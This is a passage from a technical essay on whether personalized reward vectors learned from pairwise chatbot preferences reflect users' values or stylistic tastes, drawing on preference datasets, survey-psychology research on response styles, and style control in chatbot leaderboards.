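PRISM's limit of 50 words per reply also restricts what the dataset can show about length. Its pairs include one-word answers and refusals alongside answers of several sentences, so a vector can capture a user's dislike of very short replies. It cannot capture whether the user prefers 100 words or 500, because nobody in PRISM faced that choice. A small weight on length in a vector fitted to PRISM is therefore weak evidence that the user is indifferent to length.

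In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the candidate replies. Their style is more consistent, and they differ more in topic and values. The feature for traditional choices that respect authority is close to what Schwartz calls tradition and conformity, and the two replies differ on it in a fifth of the pairs. This removes the most basic obstacle to learning a value from users' choices, which is that the replies don't differ in it.

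But users may choose between replies that differ in values for reasons unrelated to those values. The large penalty for sustainability is an example. A user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and one reply suggests classic evening wear while another recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Movva and colleagues conclude from such cases that annotators were mostly rejecting advice irrelevant to the request. A user vector fitted to these choices could put a negative weight on environmental concern even if the user cares about the environment but wanted help with clothes.

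The prompts made this problem more likely. Annotators started with prewritten prompts and only later wrote their own. Zhang and colleagues used a model to generate the prewritten prompts and told it to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects, which left mostly writing, shopping, travel and planning. As a result, the replies expressed diverse values, but the questions seldom involved values. An ideal dataset for this purpose would combine PRISM's prompts on contested topics with Community Alignment's varied replies.

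### Weights for individual annotators

Movva and colleagues also used Community Alignment to estimate how much people differ. They replaced the single weight β_j with a separate weight for each annotator, drawn from a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. They fitted a regression to each annotator's choices, then estimated how much the weights varied beyond sampling error. The researchers call a feature subjective if its τ_j is large, meaning people disagree about it.

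These are the five most subjective features. The 18% in the fourth column is the study's own estimate, and the other shares follow from the same normal distribution.

| Feature of the reply | Mean weight | Spread, τ | Annotators who lean the other way | Value or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, not an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% | Style |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% | Style |
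| Practical suggestions, with no turn to ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% | Mixed |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% | Mostly value |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% | Mixed |

The preference for prose or lists varies across annotators about twice as much as the preference for any other feature. Preferences for features such as whether a reply discusses food vary least, with spreads of 0.07 or 0.08. The pattern is fairly stable: when the researchers estimated the spreads separately in two random halves of the annotators, the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.77.

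The classification in the last column is a matter of judgment. In the Inglehart–Welzel scheme, environmental protection is a self-expression value, but a person's weight on sustainability also reflects how much irrelevant advice annoys them. Spiritual reflections suggest traditional values, but the feature contrasts them with practical details, and a religious person may still want a practical answer.

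Differences by political orientation are some evidence that values affect which replies people choose. Movva and colleagues found that the weights on spiritual reflections and on sustainability varied significantly with annotators' politics, and that the weight on traditional choices that respect authority varied by country. The weight on prose varied with age, education and gender, but they do not report a significant difference by politics. We would expect this pattern if values had some influence on people's choices and formatting were a separate matter of taste. The tests show that the groups differ but do not measure by how much, and a group difference is not enough to infer an individual's preferences.

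The researchers personalized only one feature, the preference between prose and lists. They first fitted one set of weights to the less active half of the annotators, those with fewer than 100 annotations. For each more active annotator, they then estimated a personal weight on that feature from between 1 and 16 conversations and tested it on the person's remaining conversations. The gain in AUC grew with the number of conversations and reached 1.1% at 16. With only a few conversations, choosing those in which the replies differed most in format gave larger gains than choosing at random.

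So the whole gain came from a preference about presentation. The researchers chose formatting partly because adapting to it poses little risk, whereas adapting to political or moral preferences could put people in echo chambers. They also note that the data are too sparse to estimate many personal weights at once. The experiment doesn't show whether personal weights on sustainability or spirituality would have helped.

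### Two results from the same dataset

This gain appears to conflict with the null result of Eldagla and colleagues. On Community Alignment, they found that removing the per-user deviations changed accuracy by less than the 0.19-point spread across fits. If people differ in their taste for lists, their deviations should have captured this, and removing them should have lowered accuracy.

By a rough calculation, adapting to each annotator's preference on this feature could have raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. Paired replies differ in the feature 16% of the time, and a shared model predicts the list in all those pairs. About 18% of annotators lean towards prose instead, and the estimated weights imply that they pick it about 64% of the time. Predicting prose for them would raise accuracy on their pairs from 36% to 64%, an overall gain of 0.16 × 0.18 × 0.28 = 0.008. This is close to an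 upper limit, because it assumes that the model has everyone's exact weight and that nothing else about the replies affects the choice. It is still about four times the spread across fits, so a method that captured most of it should have shown a gain.

The amount of data per person probably doesn't explain the difference. The median annotator made 67 choices in 26 conversations, so 16 conversations contain about 41 choices. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 pairs per user and kept 60% of conversation turns for training, or about 135 pairs. That is about 45 choices if each choice among four replies produced three pairs.

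A more likely explanation is that Reward Basis Decomposition had more to learn from those choices. Movva and colleagues estimated one number per person, for a feature they already knew people disagreed about. Reward Basis Decomposition had to find the directions on which people differ while also estimating each person's position on them, usually with five or more numbers per user. With only one number, it could not have represented this taste at all, because every user's direction is then a multiple of the same vector, and a deviation can reverse all of a person's predictions or none of them. The pooled null result includes these one-number fits, but the fits with more numbers showed no gain either.

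Regularization would make this disadvantage worse. The best estimate of a personal weight keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of its apparent departure from the average, where τ is the feature's spread and s is the standard error from that person's choices. If s is 0.3, the fraction is 66% for the taste for prose and 7% for a feature with a spread of 0.08. Movva and colleagues matched the penalty to each feature's spread, but Eldagla and colleagues applied the same penalty to every direction in the embedding space. A uniform penalty either leaves in noise from the other directions or removes most of the taste for prose along with the noise. Trying nine strengths of this penalty, as they did, would not solve the problem.

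The two studies also used different people and different measures. Movva and colleagues used the data as of May 2025, before a second wave of recruitment that autumn, and personalized only for the more active annotators. Eldagla and colleagues included less active users, but they found no gain among the most active ones either. They measured accuracy, which changes only when a personal weight reverses a prediction. Movva and colleagues measured AUC, which can rise even if no prediction is reversed, for example when a model lowers the predicted probability that someone indifferent to format will choose the list.

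Differences in the embeddings seem less important for a preference about formatting. The reward model behind the null result does represent formatting, since its scoring direction has a cosine of 0.36 with the formatting concept vector.

Part of the positive result may reflect a difference between groups of annotators rather than between individuals. The shared weights came from less active annotators, while the test used more active ones. If active annotators as a group minded prose less, each personal weight would shift in the same direction and improve the predictions without distinguishing one active annotator from another. Movva and colleagues compared the personal weights with the fixed shared model. Testing each annotator with another active annotator's weight, as Eldagla and colleagues did with whole directions, would show how much of the gain is personal. The estimated spread of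 0.42 suggests that some of it is, because the spread describes differences among annotators rather than between the two groups.

The most plausible reading is that people in Community Alignment differ in their taste for lists, and that Reward Basis Decomposition was not sensitive enough to detect this. For values, the same calculation shows that knowing each person's weight would improve accuracy by at most about 0.2 points for sustainability and 0.3 points for spiritual reflections. Even if a method estimated the weights perfectly, gains of that size would be hard to distinguish from the 0.19-point spread across fits. The null result therefore cannot rule out differences in values as large as those Movva and colleagues estimated. A better test would fit personal weights on these named features, using only prompts to which they are relevant.

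## Whether a taste in style can express a value

Some preferences may reflect both style and values, although the question assumes that each is one or the other. A liking for bullet points is easy to class as style alone, but a user might prefer cautious wording because she thinks it wrong to claim more than one knows. A vector that captures her preference would also capture something about her values, so it would support both the style account and the values account.

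Gârbacea suggests, for example, that a liking for admitted uncertainty may reflect epistemic humility. Past choices alone can't confirm this, but someone who values humility should choose differently in some new situation from someone who only likes the style. Identifying that situation gives the distinction between value and taste a practical meaning.

### Preferences that could be either

Suppose a user regularly picks hedged replies, with phrases such as "the evidence is mixed". She may like the modest tone, or she may care about honesty. She then asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and is offered a plain "no" and a "no" softened by "perhaps" and "in most cases". She should choose the plain answer if she cares about honesty, because the doubt in the other is false, and the softened one if she likes the tone. A second test would offer her a brusque reply that mentions a failed drug trial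 and a gentle one that leaves it out. Here she should choose the brusque reply if she cares about honesty and the gentle one if she likes a modest tone.

A user might like deferential replies out of a taste for courtesy or out of a belief that people should respect rank and experience. Suppose the user asks whether a junior nurse should question a surgeon's instruction in front of the team, and sees two equally courteous replies, one advising the nurse to comply and the other advising her to speak up. A user who believes in respecting rank has a reason to prefer the advice to comply, while one who only likes courtesy should be indifferent. The same pair can test a liking for directness, since a user who thinks people owe each other candour should prefer the advice to speak up and one who just enjoys brisk prose should have no preference. Gârbacea points out that one person may want directness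 for one task and circumspection for another. This is consistent with holding a value, because someone may believe that candour is right in a review of a colleague's work and cruel in a letter of condolence.

A preference for neutrality on contested topics is harder to interpret. A user who picks balanced replies about abortion may dislike heated prose, or may believe that a system with millions of users shouldn't try to sway their opinions. She may also just expect that a model that took a side would take the opposing one. Researchers could test for a dislike of heated prose by offering her a calm reply that takes a position and a heated one that sets out both sides. They could then offer a balanced reply and one that argues for her own view. She should still prefer the balanced reply if she objects to the system swaying people, but not if she only wanted to avoid the opposing view. Someone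 who likes balance in general would presumably also want it in an answer about the best chess opening, where political influence isn't a concern.

A test of why a user always picks the shorter reply has to change whose time is at stake. She may be impatient, or she may think that writers should respect their readers' time. Suppose she now needs a notice for 200 colleagues, and the model can give her a long draft at once or a short one after she answers several questions. Impatience would lead her to take the long draft, while respect for readers would lead her to spend her own time on the short one to save theirs. A taste for terse prose could also lead her to the short draft, so this test separates impatience from respect better than it separates taste from respect.

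Some of these preferences may reflect the user's situation rather than her tastes or values. Gârbacea notes that the same user may want different replies when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. A user who chose several hedged replies in a row might only have been worried about her health that week.

### Substance and style in psychology

Psychologists have had a similar dispute since the 1930s about people who describe themselves favourably. A social desirability scale lists admirable but rare behaviour, such as never gossiping, and counts how much of it a person claims. A high score may reflect style, if the person is exaggerating, or what psychologists call substance, if the person really is unusually well behaved.

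Researchers often used these scores to correct other questionnaires, by statistically removing whatever the desirability score predicted. McCrae and Costa (1983) tested this correction in *Social desirability scales* by comparing the self-ratings of 215 people aged 27 to 89 with ratings by their spouses. If desirability scores measure exaggeration, correcting for them should bring self-ratings closer to the spouses' ratings. In most cases the correction moved them further apart, and they concluded that the scales reflected real traits.

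*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) quotes the 1983 figures for neuroticism, the tendency to experience distress. Self-ratings correlated at 0.58 with spouses' ratings and at −0.49 with desirability scores. If desirability scores were unrelated to spouses' ratings, correcting for them would have raised the 0.58 to 0.58/√(1 − 0.49²) = 0.67, but it fell to 0.49. A fall of that size requires a correlation of about −0.3 between desirability scores and spouses' ratings, which means that spouses also tended to see people with high desirability scores as calmer.

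However, spouses may flatter too. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues measured the desirability scores of both partners in 70 couples. Spouses with higher scores rated their partners as less neurotic (a correlation of −0.27), more agreeable (0.24) and more conscientious (0.33). If both partners exaggerate, their ratings agree partly for that reason, and the correction removes some of this agreement. But this probably doesn't explain the whole 1983 result. Even if partners always had identical desirability scores, a correlation of −0.27 would be slightly too weak to produce the −0.3, and real couples are less alike than that. The comparison is rough, and 70 couples were too few for Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues to test their explanation directly.

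Later research mostly suggests a mixture. *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style* (Connelly and Chang, 2016) combined studies with self-ratings, other people's ratings and measures of performance. Exaggeration had some influence on desirability scales, but conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness had more. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) compared scores on the scales with behaviour in economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, across 41 samples and 8,980 people. Scores should correlate negatively with generosity if high scorers are less generous than they claim, and positively if they really are virtuous. The correlation was close to zero. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales clearly measure neither exaggeration nor virtue, though the two could also have cancelled each other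 out.

Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 Dutch adults through six annual surveys. Their underlying levels of social desirability correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 between years. Perinelli takes this as evidence that the scores reflect a trait, but answering styles are stable too, so stability alone doesn't settle the question. Stable differences can also coexist with temporary exaggeration. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees gave more flattering answers as applicants than three years later, but their rank order stayed quite stable.

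### Answering styles and culture

The dispute extends to how people use rating scales. He and Van de Vijver (2013), in *A general response style factor*, studied 1,664 people in the Netherlands, about two-thirds of them first- or second-generation immigrants. A single factor linked several answering styles. People high on it favoured the ends of the scale and gave socially desirable answers, while people low on it tended to agree or choose the midpoint. He and Van de Vijver interpret the factor as a communication filter, and later work describes it as a volume control that amplifies some people's answers and moderates others'.

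*Response Styles and Personality Traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, tested across countries whether this factor is more than a habit in using scales. It compared the factor with answers to a forced-choice questionnaire, in which people pick the statements most and least like them. A habit in using scales should be unrelated to those answers, because the questionnaire has no scales. Nobody can agree with everything or choose the extremes in this format, so it resembles the pairwise choices behind a user vector. Countries whose people gave more amplified answers in other surveys still came out as more competitive, less modest and less democratic. The researchers conclude that correcting for answering style would remove real differences in personality.

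That conclusion is less secure for individuals. In He and colleagues' analysis of 184,433 people, differences between countries accounted for only 13% of the variation in the general style. The links between answering styles and five broad personality traits also differed between questionnaires. Answering styles may also distort comparisons. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, correcting for extreme and neutral answers changed the countries' ranking, which may partly explain why the uncorrected ranking was puzzling.

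The closest parallel to the case of deference is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. Lechner, Partsch and colleagues (2019), in *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding*, analysed answers from 90,347 people in 60 countries. Acquiescence was higher among people who valued conformity and tradition, and considerably higher in countries with strong norms of deference. Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak, in *Acquiescence response styles*, found that conservatism explained some of the differences in acquiescence among almost 40,000 Europeans. For some people, then, agreeing with a questionnaire may be a form of politeness that fits their values. But both studies also found more acquiescence among less educated people, who may agree more because they find the questions harder.

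Who acquiesces most also depends on the format of the questions. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues compared two formats in 55 cultural groups. On agree–disagree scales, acquiescence was strongest among people who saw themselves as similar to others. When participants instead rated how much they resembled people in short written portraits, acquiescence was strongest among those who saw themselves as self-reliant but connected to others. This suggests that acquiescence doesn't simply express deference, since the same kind of person should then acquiesce most in both formats.

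### Independent dimensions or evidence of values

Researchers who build controlled tests usually treat style and values as independent. *EVALUESTEER* combines every value profile with every set of styles, partly because no large set of human judgments systematically varies both. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) go further in *APM*, a benchmark that covers only style, by randomizing the link between users' attributes and their preferences. Each simulated user writes prompts in a certain manner, such as enthusiastically. A hidden table C of random weights converts these attributes, a_u, into preferences about replies, p_u = C a_u. Enthusiastic users may like persuasive replies in one run and dislike them in another, so relying on stereotypes doesn't help a model. A model that ignores the user's history has an expected win rate of 50%.

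Such precautions are warranted. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, a judge model scored its reply 1.78 for personalization, against 0.81 for a generic reply. Assuming independence also prevents researchers from redescribing every taste as a value, for example by calling a preference for long answers thoroughness and a preference for short ones consideration. That would make the values account true whatever a vector contained.

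Some style preferences are arguably evidence of values, since the two probably go together in real people, as the research on deference suggests. A user's preference for deferential replies would then be weak evidence of her attachment to tradition. But if the correlation were 0.3, the preference would account for only 9% of the variation in that attachment, and a system that relied on it would misjudge many users.

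These positions conflict less if style and values have to be independent only in the replies, not in the people. If the replies pair every style with every value, researchers can estimate separately how much weight a user gives to each. They can then measure whether people with a certain taste also tend to hold a certain value. *APM*'s random table rules out finding such a link. That is appropriate for testing whether a model learns from a user's history, but not for studying what real people's tastes mean.

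### A working criterion

A preference resembles a value to the degree that it persists across topics and wordings, it predicts the person's choices about content, and the person endorses it on reflection. This follows Schwartz's description of values as beliefs that apply across situations and serve as standards for judgment. Neither persistence nor prediction is enough alone, because habits in how people answer questions also persist, and a correct prediction about content could rest on an attitude to one subject.

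Endorsement has its own problems. Most people would like to think they care about honesty, the kind of bias that led psychologists to write desirability scales. People also have limited knowledge of their own habits. *Assessment of the General Response Style* (He and Van de Vijver, 2019) compared how students in 12 countries said they tend to answer with how they actually used rating scales, and most of the correlations were weak. People reflecting on a preference should therefore look at their past choices and at the preference's drawbacks, such as hedged advice being harder to act on.

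Researchers need to apply the persistence condition carefully, as preferences for hedged answers show. A user who likes the tone of hedging wants it on every topic, while one who cares about honesty wants it only on open questions. The second user's preference for hedging is therefore less persistent, but she consistently prefers confidence that matches the evidence. Researchers would miss this if they only checked whether she always chose the hedged reply.

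A taste for hedging and a concern for honesty can be written as two different rewards. Let H be 1 for a hedged reply and 0 for a plain one, and let U be 1 if the question is open and 0 if it is settled. The taste for hedging gives a reply the reward H, and the concern for honesty gives it −|H − U|. On an open question, both rewards put the hedged reply one point ahead, so the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing it is 0.73. On a settled question, that probability is still 0.73 under the taste for hedging, but 0.27 under the concern for honesty. If all of a user's feedback came from open questions, nobody could tell from it which reward was hers.

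Researchers could apply the whole criterion by adding settled questions, varying the hedging phrases, and offering pairs of equally hedged replies, one of which omits an inconvenient study. They could then show the user her choices and ask which replies she would want a friend to rely on. If she preferred hedging only when the evidence was uncertain, rejected the omissions and stood by those choices, her preference would be strongly value-like. If she always picked the hedged reply and didn't mind the omissions, her preference would be a taste, even if she sincerely called it honesty.

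A user vector can represent a concern for honesty only if the embedding contains something like the mismatch |H − U|. It could, because the embedding covers the prompt and reply together. But if the frozen model represents only how confident a reply sounds, a user who cares about honesty will have a vector similar to that of a user who just likes hedging.

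## Removing style statistically: methods from survey psychology

A user vector might give high scores to traditional replies because the user is attached to tradition, or because traditional replies tend to be long and she likes long replies. One way to separate these explanations is to measure her taste for length, remove the part of the vector it predicts, and check whether the remainder is still related to tradition. Statisticians call this partialling out, and survey psychologists have long used it to correct for people's habits in filling in questionnaires. Some of their methods suit user vectors well, while others correct for problems that don't arise with pairwise choices.

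### How answering styles distort surveys

Researchers have mainly studied four answering styles: acquiescence (agreeing with statements regardless of their content), disacquiescence (disagreeing regardless of content), extreme responding (choosing the ends of the scale) and midpoint responding (choosing the middle). According to a review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), *Response Styles in Survey Research*, acquiescence raises average scores. Midpoint responding pulls averages towards the middle and makes people look more alike, while extreme responding makes them look more different.

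Answering styles can also create correlations. People who agree with everything score high on questionnaires about both health and national pride, and people who rarely agree score low on both, so the scores correlate even if the attitudes are unrelated. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, examined this among consumers in 11 European Union countries. Health consciousness correlated at 0.40 with concern for quality and at 0.28 with ethnocentrism. After they controlled for answering styles, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.02. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas find the corrected figures more plausible because nobody would expect health consciousness to go with ethnocentrism. They are judging from theory, since no error-free measure of either attitude was available.

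Surveying the same people again doesn't remove the distortion, because studies in the review found that answering styles persisted over a year, and acquiescence over four years. Age, education and gender are poor substitutes for measuring the styles directly. In a Belgian sample, demographic variables explained between 1.4% and 8.3% of the variation, depending on the style.

### Five corrections

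The oldest remedy is to balance the questionnaire by pairing each statement in favour of tradition with one against it. Suppose someone gives 6 out of 7 to "Religion should guide schooling" and 5 to "Schools should keep religion out". Reversing the second answer turns the 5 into a 3, so her average is 4.5, close to the neutral 4. Without the reversed statement she would have scored 6. This works if the habit of agreeing affects both statements equally and people read them as opposites, but people often don't read them that way. Some respondents read a few statements, guess what the rest are about and answer them all the same way. Good reversed statements are also hard to write, and balancing doesn't correct for extreme responding.

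Schwartz's own correction subtracts a person's average rating across all the value questions from each of their scores. If one person rates tradition 6 and averages 5, and another rates it 4 and averages 3, both get a centred score of +1. This assumes that everyone's values matter equally to them on average, so that differences in the averages reflect only how people use the scale. The assumption fails for someone who cares more than others about most things, because centring removes that difference too. Each person's centred scores also sum to zero, which lowers the correlations between values. Ten unrelated values with equal variance would correlate at −0.11 with one another after centring.

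Researchers can instead measure each person's answering style on a separate set of questions and include it as a predictor in later regressions. The questions should cover unrelated subjects, so that no real attitude would lead someone to agree with all of them. *Measuring Extreme Response Style* (Greenleaf, 1992) scores extreme responding as the proportion of answers at the ends of the scale. This score is more accurate if the questions are uncorrelated and attract extreme answers equally often. *Using item response theory to measure extreme response style in marketing research* (De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues) relaxes the second condition with a model in which some questions can reveal the style better than others.

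Baumgartner and Steenkamp used such scores for several styles at once, and Bert Weijters and his colleagues developed the approach further. They recommend at least five questions per style in ordinary studies and 10 to 14 in studies of the styles themselves. The main assumption is that people answer the unrelated questions in the same style as the questions of interest. Some evidence goes against this, because people give more extreme answers on subjects that matter to them. A style score from questions about shampoo might therefore understate how extreme someone's answers about religion are.

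A factor model can estimate the style and the attitude together. It describes a person's answer to question j as

x_j = λ_j t + a + ε_j,

where t is the person's attitude, a is their tendency to agree, and ε_j is random error. The loading λ_j is positive for ordinary questions and negative for reversed ones, while a enters every question with the same sign and weight. That difference in signs is what allows the model to separate them. So the method needs balanced questions, and it assumes that acquiescence affects every question equally. In this basic form it cannot correct for extreme or midpoint responding, although versions based on latent classes, which sort respondents into hidden groups, can handle extreme responding as well.

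Anchoring vignettes provide a common reference point. A survey might ask people to rate how traditional they are, and then to rate a fictional woman who keeps every holiday as her grandparents did. If one person rates himself 5 and the woman 4, and another rates himself 3 and the woman 2, both place themselves just above her. The method works only if everyone understands the vignette in the same way and rates the woman by the same standard as themselves. Either condition may fail, for example if people judge strangers more strictly than themselves. Some also give several vignettes the same rating or rank them in the wrong order, which leaves their own position unclear.

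Different corrections for response style do not always give the same result. One comparison in the review measured response styles twice, once from the survey's main questions and once from unrelated questions. The correlation between the two scores was low to very low for acquiescence and moderate to strong for extreme responding. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend including questions used only to measure style where possible, and using more than one method when the result matters.

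### What carries over to pairwise choices

Asking users to choose between two replies avoids most of the problems that these corrections address. A habit of rating everything highly affects both replies equally, so pairwise choices need no adjustment for a person's average rating. Midpoint responding can occur only if the system allows ties.

The size of a user vector is the nearest counterpart to extreme responding. It reflects both how much someone cares and how consistently they choose. Comparing users by the size of their rewards therefore has the same flaw as comparing ratings from people who use the scale differently.

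Some users show position bias, favouring whichever reply appears first or on the left. A model can account for this by adding a constant κ_u for each user to the first reply's score. With κ_u = 0.5, a user picks the first of two equally good replies 62% of the time. Showing the replies in random order keeps the bias from favouring any particular content, but the bias still adds noise to the choices. κ_u can't be estimated from a dataset that lists only the chosen and rejected replies, because it doesn't record which came first.

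The five corrections have these counterparts for user vectors:

| Survey method | Counterpart for user vectors | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced questions | Pairs in which the traditional reply is longer as often as it is shorter | Lengthening a reply may change its content |
| Centring on a person's average | Already part of a pairwise choice | Leaves any taste that favours one reply over the other |
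| Style scores from unrelated questions | A taste for length estimated on prompts where no value is at stake | The taste may change with the subject |
| Method factor | Shared style directions, with a weight for each user | The model may assign a value to style, or the reverse |
| Anchoring vignettes | A set of pairs, differing only in style, that every user judges | Users may see a difference in content |

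The third counterpart looks especially practical, because most chatbot prompts involve no contested value. A user's choices between answers about spreadsheets could show how much she likes long replies, and researchers could then adjust for that preference when they analyse her choices between answers about religion or schooling.

Correcting a survey for the habit of agreeing with everything should make it more accurate, because that habit hides what a person thinks. But a taste for brevity is a real preference, and a system that removed it from the user vector would write worse replies for that user. Researchers therefore have reason to partial out style when they want to know what else a vector contains, but not when they want to use the vector to predict choices.

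### A style slope for each user

PRISM-X controlled for length with a single effect for all participants, so it could not remove tastes on which they differed. A model for user vectors could give each user their own weights on style. Let s be a list of measured differences in style between the chosen and rejected replies, such as the number of words, headings and list items. A regression over everyone's pairs predicts the embedding difference Δ from s, and Δ_⊥ is the part it fails to predict. The regression needs no constant, because swapping the two replies reverses the sign of both Δ and s. The probability that user u makes the recorded choice is then

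P = σ(γ_uᵀs + Δ_⊥ᵀVw_u).

The style slopes γ_u describe how user u responds to the measured features. The second term applies the factored reward to the part of the embedding difference that remains after regressing out those features.

The opening case shows how the model divides a user's preference between style and what remains after style is removed. The embedding again has one number for length and formality and one for tradition. Suppose that, over all pairs, a reply that is one point longer is on average half a point more traditional. In a pair with Δ = (1, 1), the regression predicts (1, 0.5) from length, which leaves Δ_⊥ = (0, 0.5). Now take a user who gives tradition a weight of 2 and does not care about length. The model reproduces her choices with a style slope of 1 and a weight of 2 on the remaining tradition, because 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. When she compares the short defence of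 tradition with the long attack on it, Δ_⊥ is (0, 1.5), and the total is again −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.

The model correctly recovers her attachment to tradition. It also gives her a positive slope on length, though she is indifferent to length, because it attributes to style everything that style can predict. This makes the test conservative about the claim that the vectors capture values, but it also means that γ_u is not a pure measure of a user's taste in style.

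In linear regression, we could compute Δ_⊥ and then leave style out of the model. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a regression on the residuals alone gives the same weights as one that includes the style variables, provided that both use the same data. The Bradley–Terry formula amounts to logistic regression, where this shortcut fails for two reasons.

Logistic regression gives each pair an effective weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A pair at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one at 0.95 about 0.05. Residuals that are uncorrelated with style when all pairs count equally may be correlated with it under these weights. The weights depend on the fitted model, so nobody can calculate them before fitting it.

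In a logistic model, leaving out a variable also shrinks the weights on the other variables, even when it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose a user gives weights of 2 to both length and tradition, and two replies differ by +1 or −1 on each, independently. She chooses the more traditional reply with probability σ(4) = 0.98 if it is also longer and σ(0) = 0.5 if it is shorter. The average is 0.74, so a model without length would give tradition a weight of only 1.05. In a linear model, the weight would stay at 2. Keeping γ_uᵀs in the formula avoids both problems.

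If s is in the model and there are no penalties, using Δ instead of Δ_⊥ changes only the style slopes, not the predictions or the weight on tradition. Residualizing matters more with penalties and few choices, because a penalty shrinks γ_u and leaves some of the user's taste for length unexplained. If the second term still contained length, w_u could absorb that leftover taste. After residualizing, w_u can absorb it only to the extent that style and the residuals correlate in that user's own pairs. In 20 pairs, chance correlations of around 0.2 would be common.

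Twenty choices are also too few to estimate many slopes freely. A workable version would start everyone at the population's slopes and allow personal departures mainly for features on which people are known to differ, such as the preference for prose or lists that Movva and colleagues measured in Community Alignment. Researchers could then compare how well three models predict held-out choices, using shared style slopes, personal style slopes, and personal slopes plus personal vectors. If personal slopes improved accuracy but adding the vectors did not, the individual information would be about measured style. An improvement from adding the vectors would show that they contain information beyond measured style, though not necessarily about values.

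### Style control in chatbot rankings

Several chatbot rankings already use this kind of control, with models in place of users. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes between anonymous replies. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, August 2024) added differences in four style features to the site's Bradley–Terry regression: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression has one strength coefficient for each model and one coefficient for each style feature, shared by all voters.

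The method divides the difference in length between two answers by their total length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had a much smaller effect. Once the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

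Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and LMArena has released the code. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently in search, so in August 2025 the site made the ranking without style control the default there. In May 2026 it added two corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats, one for a bias towards the reply on the left and one for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Another ranking, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

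AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long.

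The length term in AlpacaEval's regression passes the standardized difference through tanh, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as just under 1. Its coefficient is fitted separately for each evaluated model, whereas Arena uses one coefficient for all of them. AlpacaEval's regression is therefore closer in form to a model with personal style slopes, although its slopes vary by the chatbot being evaluated rather than by the person or model judging it.

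The control made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked it to be verbose. With the control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This shows closer agreement with what people prefer on average, but it is little evidence of what any one person prefers.

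Statistical control can mistake quality for style when the two overlap completely, as a deliberate attack on the length-controlled score shows. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length, and setting the length term to zero raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the win rate to 12.2%. Similarly, if the only secular replies a user saw were very short, a model with a style slope could attribute her dislike of secular content to the replies' length.

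### Partial correlation

For a vector that somebody else has already fitted, a simpler method is to correlate it with a survey of the users' values and control for their taste in style. This requires one number per user from the vector. A single coordinate would not do, because its meaning depends on the basis. Researchers could use the average advantage that the user's direction gives to the more traditional reply over a fixed set of pairs. If x is this number, y the user's score for tradition in a survey, and z an independent measure of their taste for verbosity, the partial correlation is

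r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

The numerator subtracts the correlation that x and y would have if verbosity were their only link. The denominator rescales the result to the variation in x and y that verbosity doesn't explain.

In an invented example, the vector correlates at 0.40 with the value survey and at 0.60 with the taste for verbosity, and the survey correlates at 0.50 with that taste. The taste for verbosity alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 between the vector and the survey. The partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.30)/√(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.14. With 200 users, its 95% confidence interval would run from just above zero to 0.28, so it would be weak evidence that the vector captures anything about tradition beyond the taste for verbosity.

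If both correlations with verbosity were 0.10 instead, the result would be (0.40 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.39. The control would remove almost nothing, because the taste for verbosity would be only weakly correlated with the vector and the value. Style could therefore explain most of a 0.40 correlation between the vector and the value or almost none of it, and readers can't tell which without the other two correlations.

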